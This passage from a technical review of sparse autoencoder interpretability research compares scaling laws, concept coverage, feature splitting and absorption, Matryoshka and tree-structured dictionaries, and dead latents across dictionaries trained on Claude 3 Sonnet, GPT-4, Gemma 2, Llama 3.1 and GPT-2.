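O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted power laws to the reconstruction error of dictionaries trained on text embeddings, each a single vector summarising a whole passage. They embedded about 425,000 abstracts of astronomy and computer science papers and trained TopK dictionaries with roughly 3,000 to 14,000 latents. The error fell as $n^{-a}$, where $n$ is the number of latents and $a$ was between 0.12 and 0.18, increasing with $k$, the number of latents active per input. The exponent for compute was between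 0.11 and 0.16, so ten times the compute reduced the error by 22% to 31%. The power laws fitted closely, with $R^2$ above 0.93, and included no term for irreducible error.

OpenAI's formula gives similar width exponents, 0.13 at $k = 16$ and 0.19 at $k = 64$, which also rise with $k$. The two sets of exponents are not fully comparable, because OpenAI's describe only the part of the error above the floor. The study shows that the power-law form extends to another kind of vector and a much smaller scale. It isn't a test on an open model, because its embeddings came from text-embedding-3-small, an OpenAI model that outsiders can query but not inspect.

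*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test on open models. It measured the error of 844 residual-stream dictionaries from Gemma Scope, covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and fitted a version of OpenAI's formula at each layer. Most layers have only two widths, too few to estimate an error floor, so the main fits omit that term. The fitted exponent varies a good deal with depth, starting high, dropping in the middle layers and peaking about five-sixths of the way through the model, where OpenAI had placed its GPT-4 dictionaries. At that depth and $k = 50$, the Gemma exponents are within about 0.03 of GPT-4's 0.181.

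The two nearly matching exponents come from different kinds of fit. GPT-4's fit includes a floor, which flattens the total error, so a fit without one would give a lower exponent for the same data. If OpenAI's formula holds at the widths of Gemma Scope, GPT-4's total error at $k = 50$ would fall from 0.48 at 16K to 0.39 at 128K, and a fit without a floor would give an exponent of 0.10. The Gemma figure calculated the same way is about 0.15. Three layers of the 2B model had dictionaries at more widths, so Zaher and colleagues could include a floor there. They obtained exponents of 0.38 to 0.40, about twice GPT-4's. In both like-for-like comparisons, Gemma's error falls faster with width than GPT-4's. OpenAI's result on subject model size would predict a difference in this direction, although the dictionaries also differ in sparsity rule and training budget, and the two teams normalised error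 differently.

Wider dictionaries did not always have lower error. At the first two layers of Gemma 2 9B, the 128K dictionary had a higher error than the 16K one at $k = 50$. Zaher and colleagues removed data points that no curve of OpenAI's form could fit, and most of these came from dictionaries with about 524,000 or a million latents. They attribute this to training budgets that grew more slowly than width, which left the widest dictionaries furthest from convergence.

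| Subject model | Widths | Exponent of error in width |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Not given for the sweep | None stated; power law in compute only |
| GPT-4 | Up to 16M, widest excluded from the fit | 0.16 at $k = 32$ and 0.18 at $k = 50$, with a floor |
| OpenAI text embeddings | 3K to 14K | 0.12 to 0.18, no floor |
| Gemma 2, original evaluation | 16K to 524K | None fitted; wider is better |
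| Llama 3.1 8B | 32K, 128K | None fitted; wider is better |
| Gemma 2, 2026 analysis | 16K to 1M | About 0.15 at five-sixths depth, no floor; 0.38 to 0.40 at three layers of 2B, with a floor |

The general form of OpenAI's law therefore has reasonable support on Gemma 2, but its constants are specific to one layer of one model. Anthropic studied a middle layer, and on Gemma 2, widening the dictionary helps less at middle layers than at the layers OpenAI chose.

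### What the remaining error consists of

OpenAI attributed the floor to noise. According to Zaher and colleagues, Gao and colleagues tested whether this was plausible by training dictionaries on random 768-dimensional vectors. The error fell with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for activations from GPT-2 small, which have the same number of dimensions. If activations were a mixture of structured and random parts, the error on the structured part would shrink as dictionaries grew, while the error on the random part would hardly change.

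Zaher and colleagues propose a second cause that doesn't require noise. Activations at a given layer may lie close to a curved surface inside a much larger space. A few latents added together can reach only points in a flat subspace, so they leave an error wherever the surface bends away from it. To test this, they generated 150 artificial surfaces in 128 dimensions, varied their curvature and number of dimensions independently, and trained dictionaries of five widths on each. For surfaces with at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions alone accounted for 82% of the variation in how fast error fell with width, while curvature accounted for 9%. Curvature accounted for 51% of the variation in the error left at the largest width, and the number of dimensions for 23%. The dictionaries reconstructed completely flat surfaces almost without error.

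In Gemma 2, curvature and dimension rise and fall together across layers, so comparing layers can't separate their effects. Zaher and colleagues could fit an error floor at six layers, three in each model, and within each model the layers with higher curvature and dimension had higher floors. This is suggestive but rests on only two rankings of three layers each. The argument from curvature also weakens as a dictionary grows, because each group of latents then has to cover a smaller, flatter patch of the surface. Zaher and colleagues therefore leave open whether the error would persist in an infinitely wide dictionary.

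Earlier work by Joshua Engels and colleagues also suggests that part of the error persists as dictionaries grow. At the middle layers of Gemma 2, the nonlinear part of the error stayed roughly constant while dictionary width increased tenfold. This is consistent with a lower limit on reconstruction error, whatever its cause.

Curved structure could also change what the extra latents are for. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as dividing $N$ latents among the features in the data. Suppose first that each feature is either present or absent, and that one latent captures it completely. The best dictionary then gives one latent to each of the $N$ most common features. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+a)}$, the features left out contribute an error proportional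 to $N^{-a}$. Under these assumptions, a long tail of rare features is enough to produce a power law in reconstruction error, and each added latent covers one more concept.

The outcome can be very different if some features are manifolds, meaning their values form a continuous shape, such as a circle for the days of the week. A dictionary can keep reducing its error on a circle by assigning latents to ever shorter arcs. Suppose the error on such a feature falls as $n^{-b}$, where $n$ is the number of latents assigned to it. When $b$ is less than $a$, new latents eventually reduce error more by dividing up common manifolds than by covering rare features. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold and all the others simple. A dictionary with 100 million latents covered only 3 million features, though its error would still have followed a power law.

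Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave this way, and their evidence leans against it. On artificial spheres where every point was the same distance from the centre, dictionaries kept benefiting from more latents into the thousands. When the distance varied, as it would if a feature could be present at different strengths, the benefit ended at about two latents per dimension. They also looked for crowding in Gemma Scope dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, since latents that share a small manifold should point in nearly the same direction, but few did. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents whose nearest neighbour was almost parallel, but in the one they examined closely, all of those neighbours were dead.

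Reconstruction error can therefore fall whether a dictionary covers many concepts or few. A dictionary can also grow without covering new concepts through feature splitting, in which new latents subdivide concepts it already had. To find out which concepts a dictionary covers, researchers have to look for them directly.

### Which concepts get a latent

Templeton and colleagues did this for chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 examples of each. They gave Sonnet a prompt containing the concept, took the five latents most active on the final token, and had Sonnet write an explanation of each. A person then judged whether any explanation named that specific concept as the main thing the latent responded to. They compared the results with how often each name occurred in a stand-in for the dictionary's training text. They counted the names with a simple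 text search, which overcounted elements such as lead because the word has other meanings.

Common concepts nearly always had a latent, and rare ones seldom did. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having one was similar for all four categories, and for each dictionary it was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for their three dictionaries nearly coincided.

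Dictionary size is best measured in live latents because so many latents were dead, about 65% at the largest width. Between the narrowest and widest dictionaries, total width grew 32-fold, but the number of live latents grew only about 11-fold, from 1 million to 12 million. By the same rule, a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents.

Zipf's law may explain the rule. Under Zipf's law, the $n$-th most common item in a collection tends to be about $1/n$ as frequent as the first, so a dictionary that learns the $N$ most common concepts would stop at a frequency proportional to $1/N$. Templeton and colleagues offer this explanation as speculation. The simple version of Michaud and colleagues' model refines this, with a threshold that falls as $N^{-(1+a)}$, where $a$ is also the exponent of the error. With GPT-4's value of 0.16, ten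 times as many latents would lower the threshold 14-fold instead of 10-fold. This difference is small enough that curves rescaled by $1/N$ would still roughly overlap, so the two companies' findings are at least compatible.

The rule makes definite predictions for open dictionaries. The table assumes that all of their latents are live, which is the most favourable case.

| Dictionary | Live latents | Even chance of a latent at slightly less than one mention per |
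|---|---|---|
| Open, 16K | 16,384 | 16,000 tokens |
| Open, 128K | 131,072 | 131,000 tokens |
| Open, 1M | 1.05 million | 1 million tokens |
| Sonnet, 1M | 1.03 million | 1 million tokens |
| Sonnet, 34M | 12 million | 12 million tokens |

At three words for every four tokens, 16,000 tokens is about 40 pages of a book, and a million tokens is seven or eight novels. A 16K dictionary should have latents for things that come up every few dozen pages, such as major countries, but should lack latents for most individual towns, buildings and minor public figures. A 1M dictionary should cover concepts about as well as Sonnet's narrowest dictionary. Anthropic's latent for the Golden Gate Bridge comes from its widest dictionary, so failing to find one in a 16K dictionary for Gemma 2 would be almost no evidence that Gemma doesn't represent the bridge. A missing latent is evidence against a closed-model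 finding only if the concept is common enough for a dictionary of that width to have learned it.

Even the widest dictionary trained on Sonnet had large gaps. Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Sonnet could list all of them and name dozens of streets in many. They conclude that Sonnet has many more features than they extracted. Some of the missing boroughs may have had latents that were not among the five most active. A dictionary can also represent a concept without a dedicated latent by combining broader ones. For example, latents for "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York State" together identify New York City. Coverage here measures whether a concept has its own latent, which is a stricter standard than whether the reconstruction preserves it.

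Open models allow partial checks. In Llama Scope, the 128K dictionary for layer 15 has a latent that activates only on Brexit, whereas the most similar latent in the 32K dictionary covers historical movements in general. Llama Scope presents this as evidence that wider dictionaries learn new concepts. Similarly, Sonnet's two wider dictionaries have a group of latents about earthquakes that has no counterpart in the narrowest. If the threshold rule holds for Brexit, the word should appear more often than about once in 131,000 tokens of the training text and less often than about once in 33,000. Anyone could check this, because the training text, SlimPajama, is public. A few hundred such counts would amount to a real replication, whereas one example, chosen from a cluster of related latents, is only consistent with the rule.

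Gao and colleagues ran a broader test on GPT-2 small. They collected 61 classification tasks, such as identifying the sentiment or language of a text, and for each one found the single latent that best predicted the answer. Wider dictionaries generally had better latents for the tasks, though Gao and colleagues describe the measure as quite noisy. The test covers broad properties that its designers expected a model to represent, so it provides little evidence about rare names and places, where Anthropic's rule applies.

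### Whose training data sets the threshold

Anthropic's rule leaves unclear which text a concept's frequency should be measured in, and this ambiguity affects every open comparison. It could be the dictionary's training text, because a dictionary can't learn a direction that is rarely active on that text. It could also be the subject model's training text, because the model may never have formed a feature for a concept that was rare there. Templeton and colleagues could not separate these two explanations because they trained the dictionaries on a mixture very similar to Sonnet's pretraining data.

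The Gemma Scope dictionaries did poorly on European Parliament proceedings, and Lieberum and colleagues suspect this is because the dictionaries were trained on mostly English text. But that text matched the pretraining mixture of the first Gemma models, so if Gemma 2 was also pretrained mostly on English, the poor results could be due to either the dictionaries' training data or the model's. The dictionaries did best on a collection of mathematics problems, which Lieberum and colleagues attribute to the problems' formulaic style, so some kinds of text may be easier to reconstruct. The test also measured the rise in language-model loss, not which concepts had latents.

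The embedding study separates the two frequencies better, though its subject model is closed. O'Neill and colleagues trained one set of dictionaries only on astronomy abstracts and another only on computer science abstracts. With fewer than 10,000 latents, these dictionaries had entries for niche scientific topics and no dead latents. Such topics are surely far rarer in general text than one mention in 10,000 tokens, so dictionaries this small should lack them if frequency in general text set the threshold. Within the astronomy collection, a topic that comes up in one abstract in 9,000 still appears about 30 times. The result supports frequency in the dictionary's own training text as the deciding factor, at least for concepts that the subject model already represents. This evidence is indirect because O'Neill and colleagues did not count frequencies and an abstract is much longer than a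 token.

To test directly whether a dictionary's training text determines which concepts it covers, researchers could train two dictionaries of the same width on one open model, using text that differs only in how often it mentions a chosen set of concepts. If the text does determine coverage, researchers could make up for a narrow dictionary by training it on text rich in the concepts they want to study. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope could then also differ in coverage because of their training text, even where the models represent the same things.

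## Feature splitting and feature absorption

Bricken and colleagues first described feature splitting, in which a wider dictionary divides up concepts that a narrower one already covered. Their dictionary with 512 latents had a single latent for base64, an encoding that writes arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Their dictionary with 4,096 latents had three. One activated mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third had no obvious pattern, but when the researchers decoded the strings it activated on, they found readable text. Together the three seemed to cover everything the original latent had activated on.

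The split latents also differed in their effect on the next token. In the narrowest dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose raised the probability of general words such as "denominator" and "remainder". A wider dictionary had a machine-learning version that favoured "dataset" and "classifier". This suggests that the finer latents follow distinctions the model uses. Splitting also explained why narrow dictionaries had many latents that activated on every instance of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word, even though the model does not need an MLP to handle statistics that simple. In wider dictionaries, the "P" latent split into many, each for a different context. The splits did not form a strict tree, because some latents in a wider dictionary combined several from a narrower one.

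In Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" latent in the dictionary with 1 million latents, two in the one with 4 million and eleven in the one with 34 million. The number of live latents also grew about 11-fold over that range, so splitting at this rate across the whole dictionary would account for all the growth. But the earthquake latents in the two wider dictionaries had no counterpart in the narrowest, so some of the added latents went to concepts that had been missing. Two examples can't show what proportion went to each use, which matters for any comparison with open dictionaries. If most of the growth is splitting, a narrow dictionary for Gemma 2 differs from Sonnet's mainly in dividing concepts less finely. If most of it is new concepts, the narrow dictionary lacks some concepts entirely.

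### Splitting in open dictionaries

In Llama Scope, He and colleagues started with a latent in Llama 3.1 8B that activates on historical events harmful to humanity, taken from a 32K dictionary at layer 15. They gathered its nearest neighbours: 24 from the 128K dictionary and six from each of two 32K dictionaries, one trained with the TopK rule and the other with ReLU and an L1 penalty. GPT-4o's labels for all 36 concerned wars, pandemics, financial crises and similar events.

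They measured nearness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two that are perpendicular. To decide what counts as close, they worked out what random directions would give. Among $F$ random directions in $D$ dimensions, the chance that any pair has a similarity above

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{12 \ln F}{D}}$$

is only about $2/F$. Llama's activation vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so $\epsilon$ is 0.174 for the 32K dictionaries and 0.186 for the 128K one. In a simulation with random vectors, the highest similarity was lower still, at 0.09 and 0.10. The two least similar latents in the group had a similarity of 0.28.

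The comparison with random directions rules out chance, but it is a weak test. He and colleagues chose the 36 latents because they were close to a single starting point, so the group was bound to be more alike than random directions. A language model's activations also don't fill the space evenly, so even unrelated latents may be more similar than random directions.

He and colleagues count the Brexit latent as a new concept, but it could just as well be a case of splitting. Its closest match in the narrower dictionaries covers historical movements, and Brexit is arguably one of them. One way to decide would be to check whether the historical-movements latent activates on text about Brexit. Another would be to add the Brexit latent to the narrower dictionary and see whether the reconstruction improves.

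Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope's series of six dictionary widths partly so that others could study feature splitting, but did not measure it themselves. They showed that latents in the wider dictionaries mostly activate less often, which had to happen whether the added latents divide old concepts or represent rare new ones. About 50 latents are active per token at every width, so the average latent is active on 0.3% of tokens in the 16K dictionary and on 0.01% in the 524K one.

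Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) ran the more direct test in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using the 16K and 32K dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. Their method, called stitching, inserts a latent from a wider dictionary into a narrower one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent carries information the narrower dictionary lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the narrower dictionary already represented that information, and adding the latent counts it twice. Such a latent can instead replace the corresponding latents in the narrower dictionary.

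The paper sorted latents by cosine similarity because testing every combination would take too much computation. A latent counts as novel if its similarity to every latent in the narrower dictionary is below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma. These cut-offs were chosen by exploring each model's data, so the shares of novel latents in the two models aren't comparable.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 (43%) had no close match in the narrowest. One of them activates on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours had a similarity of about 0.3. On inputs that activate this latent, the narrower dictionary's squared error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the wider dictionary's was 0.29 higher. The larger increase would be expected if the narrower dictionary has no latent for the phrase.

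Leask and colleagues then converted the 768-latent dictionary step by step into one with 12,288 latents. Adding novel latents lowered the error but increased the number active per token. Swapping groups of similar latents then lowered the error a little further and, on average, reduced the number active. Wider dictionaries therefore captured new information and described old information more sparsely. This supports Anthropic's mixed findings on San Francisco and earthquakes, but these dictionaries were far narrower than Sonnet's, where the balance between the two effects could be different.

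### Absorption

Splitting does little harm when the new latents divide the old latent's cases cleanly. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give an example from a Gemma Scope dictionary at the first layer of Gemma 2 2B. One latent activates on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another on those that begin with a capital, so the two can be used together to detect "starts with L". But they also found many general latents that activated on most of their cases and failed to activate on a few, where a more specific latent had taken over their role. They call this feature absorption.

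To find such holes, researchers need to know every case in which a latent should activate, as they do with spelling. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the activation vector at the word. They then looked for the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's direction.

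In one 16K dictionary at layer 3, latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" latent, with an F1 score of 0.81 (1 would mean no false alarms and no misses). But it doesn't activate on the token "short", although the probe classifies the token correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 activates on variants of the word "short". Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it activates on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 normally does, so it adds roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream.

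Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by intervention. Setting latent 1085 to zero reduced Gemma's preference for S as the answer far more than zeroing any other latent. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, which showed that the model had been relying on the part of the latent that represented "starts with S".

Someone who read just the passages that activate latent 6510 would see it activate only on words beginning with S and have no reason to doubt its label. Templeton and colleagues graded Sonnet's latents only on text that activated them, so their grades also don't measure how often a latent fails to activate on text that fits its label.

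### Why sparsity favours absorption

Absorption can lower the training loss whenever one concept implies another. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as the direction $(1, 0)$ and the word "short" as $(0, 1)$. The token "sand" then has the activation $(1, 0)$, and "short" has $(1, 1)$ because it also starts with S. Suppose also that 25 of every 100 tokens start with S, and 5 of those 25 are "short".

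A dictionary that keeps the concepts separate has the directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0, 1)$, and on "short" it activates both latents at strength 1. An absorbing dictionary changes the second direction to $(1, 1)$, so that latent 2 can reconstruct "short" by itself. It also changes the encoder of latent 1 to $(1, -1)$, so latent 1 still scores 1 on "sand" but scores $1 - 1 = 0$ on "short" and does not activate.

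| Dictionary | On the other 20 S tokens | On the 5 "short" tokens | Squared error | Total activation per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Latent 1 | Latents 1 and 2 | 0 | $20 + 5 \times 2 = 30$ |
| Absorbing | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | 0 | $20 + 5 = 25$ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every token perfectly, so any penalty on activation, however small, favours the absorbing one. Chanin and colleagues prove this for partial absorption too. If latent 2 takes over a share $\delta$ of the general direction, the expected activation is

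$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10},$$

where $p_{11}$ is the probability that both concepts are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that only the general one is. The reconstruction stays perfect for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and the penalty falls steadily as $\delta$ rises.

Their proof uses a plain L1 penalty, but the other usual sparsity rules also favor absorption. The loss for Sonnet's dictionaries also multiplies each activation by the length of its direction, which is $\sqrt{2}$ for the absorbing latent. The total in the example becomes $20 + 5 \times 1.41 = 27.1$, so absorption still lowers the penalty, but by less. A penalty on the number of active latents, as in Gemma Scope, falls from 30 to 25, though only if latent 1's activation drops to exactly zero. The TopK rule has no penalty, but absorption frees one of its $k$ places for another latent.

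Chanin and colleagues also trained autoencoders on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoders recovered all four. When one feature appeared only alongside another, more general one, the general feature's latent did not activate if the specific feature was present, as the calculation predicts. Absorption was partial when the relationship was looser. When the specific feature also appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent still activated when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

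To measure absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues looked at tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which all of a letter's main latents were inactive. They counted a token as absorbed if one other latent clearly had the largest effect on the model's answer and that latent's direction had some overlap with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classified correctly. It probably underestimates absorption because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed concept or the main latent is only weakened. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has copied the first letter to the position where the model answers.

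"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every dictionary tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and a smaller number trained for the paper on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Rates were higher in the 65K dictionaries than in the 16K ones, and higher when fewer latents were active per token (a lower L0), but showed no clear pattern across layers. In low-L0 dictionaries, the latents for a token's first letter tended to give few false positives but miss many cases, while the reverse was true in high-L0 dictionaries. No dictionary's latents identified first letters as well as the linear probes did.

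These results don't clearly predict how much absorption to expect in Sonnet. The dictionaries trained on Sonnet are much wider than the ones Chanin and colleagues tested, which should increase absorption. The number of latents active per token also matters, but Anthropic reports only that the average was below 300. Spelling may also be unusually prone to absorption. A token's identity always determines its first letter, whereas a concept such as deception is less closely tied to particular words, and in the artificial data looser ties led only to partial absorption.

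### Latents built from other latents

A sparsity penalty can also favour merging concepts that have no logical connection. Leask and colleagues give the example of three shapes in three colours. A dictionary with three latents for colour and three for shape needs two active latents to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. The second dictionary is wider and sparser but contains no new concepts. As this account predicts, some latents in the wider GPT-2 dictionaries were each similar to several latents in a narrower one.

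To see how common such combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, or "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder. The meta-SAE represented each direction as a sum of about four entries from a list of 2,304. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 latents, GPT-4o-mini received only the explanations of a latent's parts and had to pick the latent's own explanation from five options. It was right 73% of the time, against 20% for random guessing.

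The parts also resembled latents from a narrower dictionary trained directly on GPT-2. When Leask and colleagues replaced each part with the most similar latent from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. A narrower dictionary can therefore use several latents to represent much of what a wide dictionary represents with one.

The decomposition accounts for 55% of the variance in the directions, so it leaves much of each latent unexplained. It also doesn't show that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from these parts, since related concepts may just have similar directions. Absorption could produce the same pattern, because a latent for Einstein that had absorbed "starts with E" would contain that direction, and a second autoencoder would find it. For this reason, Chanin and colleagues suggest that work building on meta-SAEs might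 reduce absorption.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary width gives the basic units of a model. Narrow dictionaries leave concepts out, and the latents in wide ones are often compounds. They recommend trying several widths and choosing one to suit the task, and they are unsure whether basic units exist at all. Their evidence comes from two small models and from dictionaries far narrower than Sonnet's, so very wide ones may behave differently. But Anthropic's counts fit their conclusion. The eleven San Francisco latents describe Sonnet at only one width, so there is no reason to think that Sonnet has exactly eleven San Francisco concepts.

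### Matryoshka and tree-structured dictionaries

Since sparsity gives general latents a reason to go silent, several teams have changed the training to give them a reason to stay active. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and require the opening stretches of the list to reconstruct the activation without the rest. If $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the loss adds up the errors for several values of $m$:

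$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2 + \text{sparsity term}.$$

The early latents have to do well on their own, which pushes them towards common, general concepts.

In the example of "short", suppose the shortest stretch contains only latent 1. In the separate dictionary, latent 1 returns $(1, 0)$ for "short", which leaves a squared error of 1. In the absorbing dictionary, it returns nothing, which leaves an error of 2. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the error on each "short" token and removes one activation, which reduces the loss by $\lambda$. It lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is greater than 1, whereas in an ordinary dictionary it does so for any $\lambda$ above zero.

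In artificial data with known general and specific features, an ordinary autoencoder showed absorption and a Matryoshka one avoided it. The benefit carried over to Gemma 2 2B. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Matryoshka dictionaries had much less absorption, splitting and composition than other types on the SAEBench benchmark, with competitive reconstruction. Their scores also held steady or improved as the dictionaries grew. However, training takes more compute because each nested dictionary must reconstruct the input, and a second training run may not find the same general latents. The experimenter also chooses the size of each nested dictionary, so the levels of generality depend partly on that choice.

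Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build the hierarchy into the dictionary itself. They assign specific latents to general ones as children to parents, and a child can activate only if its parent does:

$$f_i^*(x) = f_i(x) \cdot \mathbf{1}\left[f_{\text{parent}(i)}^*(x) > 0\right].$$

If the feature "short" is a child of "starts with S", it can no longer turn off its parent without turning itself off too. The right hierarchy isn't known in advance, so training periodically moves dead child features to parents that are active often or reconstruct poorly.

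Cao and colleagues compared several designs on GPT-2 small, all with about 24,000 latents. Tree dictionaries did about as well as Matryoshka ones on absorption and splitting, and both did better than TopK. On composition, the tree did slightly worse than Matryoshka but much better than TopK, and it reconstructed activations more accurately than either. The Matching Pursuit autoencoder had the best reconstruction but more absorption and splitting than TopK, so a lower reconstruction error does not show that latents cover their concepts fully. The tree's main drawback is its many dead latents, which Cao and colleagues attribute to its rigid structure. They expect that softening the parent rule would help more than improving how children are assigned.

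Cao and colleagues also question how earlier studies identified families of latents. The usual test, which they trace to Bricken and colleagues, counts one latent as the parent of another if it is active nearly every time the other is. By this test, a latent for expressions of time such as "today" and "morning" was the parent of one for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", because it activated weakly on political text. Cao and colleagues also require the directions of both latents to align with a probe trained to detect the child's cases. Counts of splits based only on shared activations, including the links drawn between dictionaries in 2023, may therefore be too high. This objection applies less to Sonnet's San Francisco count, which relied on the latents' directions and meanings.

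Gemma Scope 2 uses the Matryoshka loss, so general latents for Gemma 3 should miss fewer relevant examples than those for Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1. The loss also makes the comparison with Sonnet less direct, because a difference could come from the loss function instead of the models. If a general latent in the older suites doesn't activate on some examples of a concept reported in a closed model, researchers need to check whether more specific latents have absorbed the concept before concluding that it is missing.

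## Latents that never activate

The share of dead latents in Sonnet's dictionaries rose with width. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it never activated over a sample of 10 million tokens, and found about 2% dead at a width of 1 million, 35% at 4 million and 65% at 34 million. They expected better training to reduce these shares. The next month, Gao and colleagues applied the same counting rule to their 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 and found only 7% dead. They also report up to 90% dead without countermeasures, but in a 2-million-latent dictionary for GPT-2 small, so the two figures don't show how much the countermeasures helped on GPT-4.

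A dictionary could have dead latents because the subject model has no more features to find, or because training failed to put those latents to use. Outsiders can't retrain Sonnet's dictionaries to find out which, but they can vary dictionary training on open models.

### How a latent dies

Gradient descent adjusts a latent's weights using only the tokens on which the latent is active. On other tokens, the latent adds nothing to the reconstruction, and a tiny change in its encoder weights usually leaves its activation at zero. A latent that is inactive on every token can become active only if other parameters change, such as the biases or the weights of competing latents.

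Many latents are dead before training begins. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained identical TopK dictionaries on models of language, images, proteins and genomes. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% did on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. To explain the difference, they split each pre-activation into two parts,

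$$z_i = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu),$$

where $w_i$ is the latent's encoder direction and $\mu$ is the average activation vector. The first part is the same for every token. Suppose one coordinate of $x$ is always close to 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A latent with a weight of −0.01 on that coordinate starts at −10, and hardly any token can lift it above zero. A latent with a weight of +0.01 starts at +10 and activates on everything. Under the TopK rule, the latents with the largest constant part also win every competition for the $k$ places, which kills others whose pre-activations are positive.

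Simon and colleagues measure the problem by $\gamma$, the length of $\mu$ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. If the varying part has a normal distribution, the share of latents whose pre-activation never rises above zero at the start is

$$\Phi(-C/\gamma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 activations. For $\gamma = 1$ the share is about 1 in 100,000. For $\gamma = 8$, roughly the value at a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, it is 30%, before counting any losses to TopK competition. GPT-2's $\gamma$ is below 1. Starting the decoder bias at the average activation removes the constant part, and in their tests this prevented nearly all of these deaths.

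Latents can also die later, when a high learning rate or a strong sparsity penalty pushes them below zero on every token. Adam, the usual optimiser, can contribute because it updates weights using running averages of past gradients, so it can keep moving a latent's weights after the latent has stopped activating. *some open source dictionaries and dictionary learning*, a 2023 post by Sam Marks, reports that Adam killed too many latents in the first few steps, before these averages had settled. Starting with a lower learning rate fixed the problem.

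### Remedies

OpenAI attributes most of its improvement to two measures. One is to start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially detects the same direction that it adds to the reconstruction. Consider a single latent with encoder direction $w$ and decoder direction $d$, both of length 1, and activation $a = w \cdot x$. Adding $a\,d$ to an empty reconstruction changes the squared error from $\lVert x \rVert^2$ to

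$$\lVert x \rVert^2 - 2a\,(d \cdot x) + a^2.$$

If $d = w$, then $d \cdot x = a$ and the error falls by $a^2$. If $d$ is an unrelated random direction, $d \cdot x$ is as likely to be negative as positive, and the error rises by $a^2$ on average, so training reduces the latent's activation, possibly to zero. Once training starts, the encoder and decoder can change independently.

OpenAI's other measure is an auxiliary loss that gives dead latents something to do. Training flags any latent that hasn't activated for 10 million tokens. It then takes the error left by the ordinary reconstruction, $r = x - \hat{x}$, and reconstructs it as $\hat{r}$, using only the flagged latents with the highest pre-activations, typically 512 of them. The full loss is

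$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert r - \hat{r} \rVert_2^2,$$

with $\alpha$ usually 1/32. The extra term adds about 10% to the compute. According to Simon and colleagues, it still gives no gradient to latents with negative pre-activations. On their artificial data it helped mainly by keeping latents that had lost the TopK competition from sinking below zero. On the models with the most dead latents, it couldn't bring the share below 75%.

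Resampling, which Bricken and colleagues used in 2023, instead periodically replaces the weights of dead latents so that they point towards activations the dictionary reconstructs badly. Gao and colleagues resampled four times while training ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 small for comparison with TopK. For similar dictionaries on GPT-4, they replaced resampling with an L1 penalty that grew over the first 5% of training. Both sets of dictionaries generally had few dead latents, so an L1 penalty doesn't by itself make most latents die.

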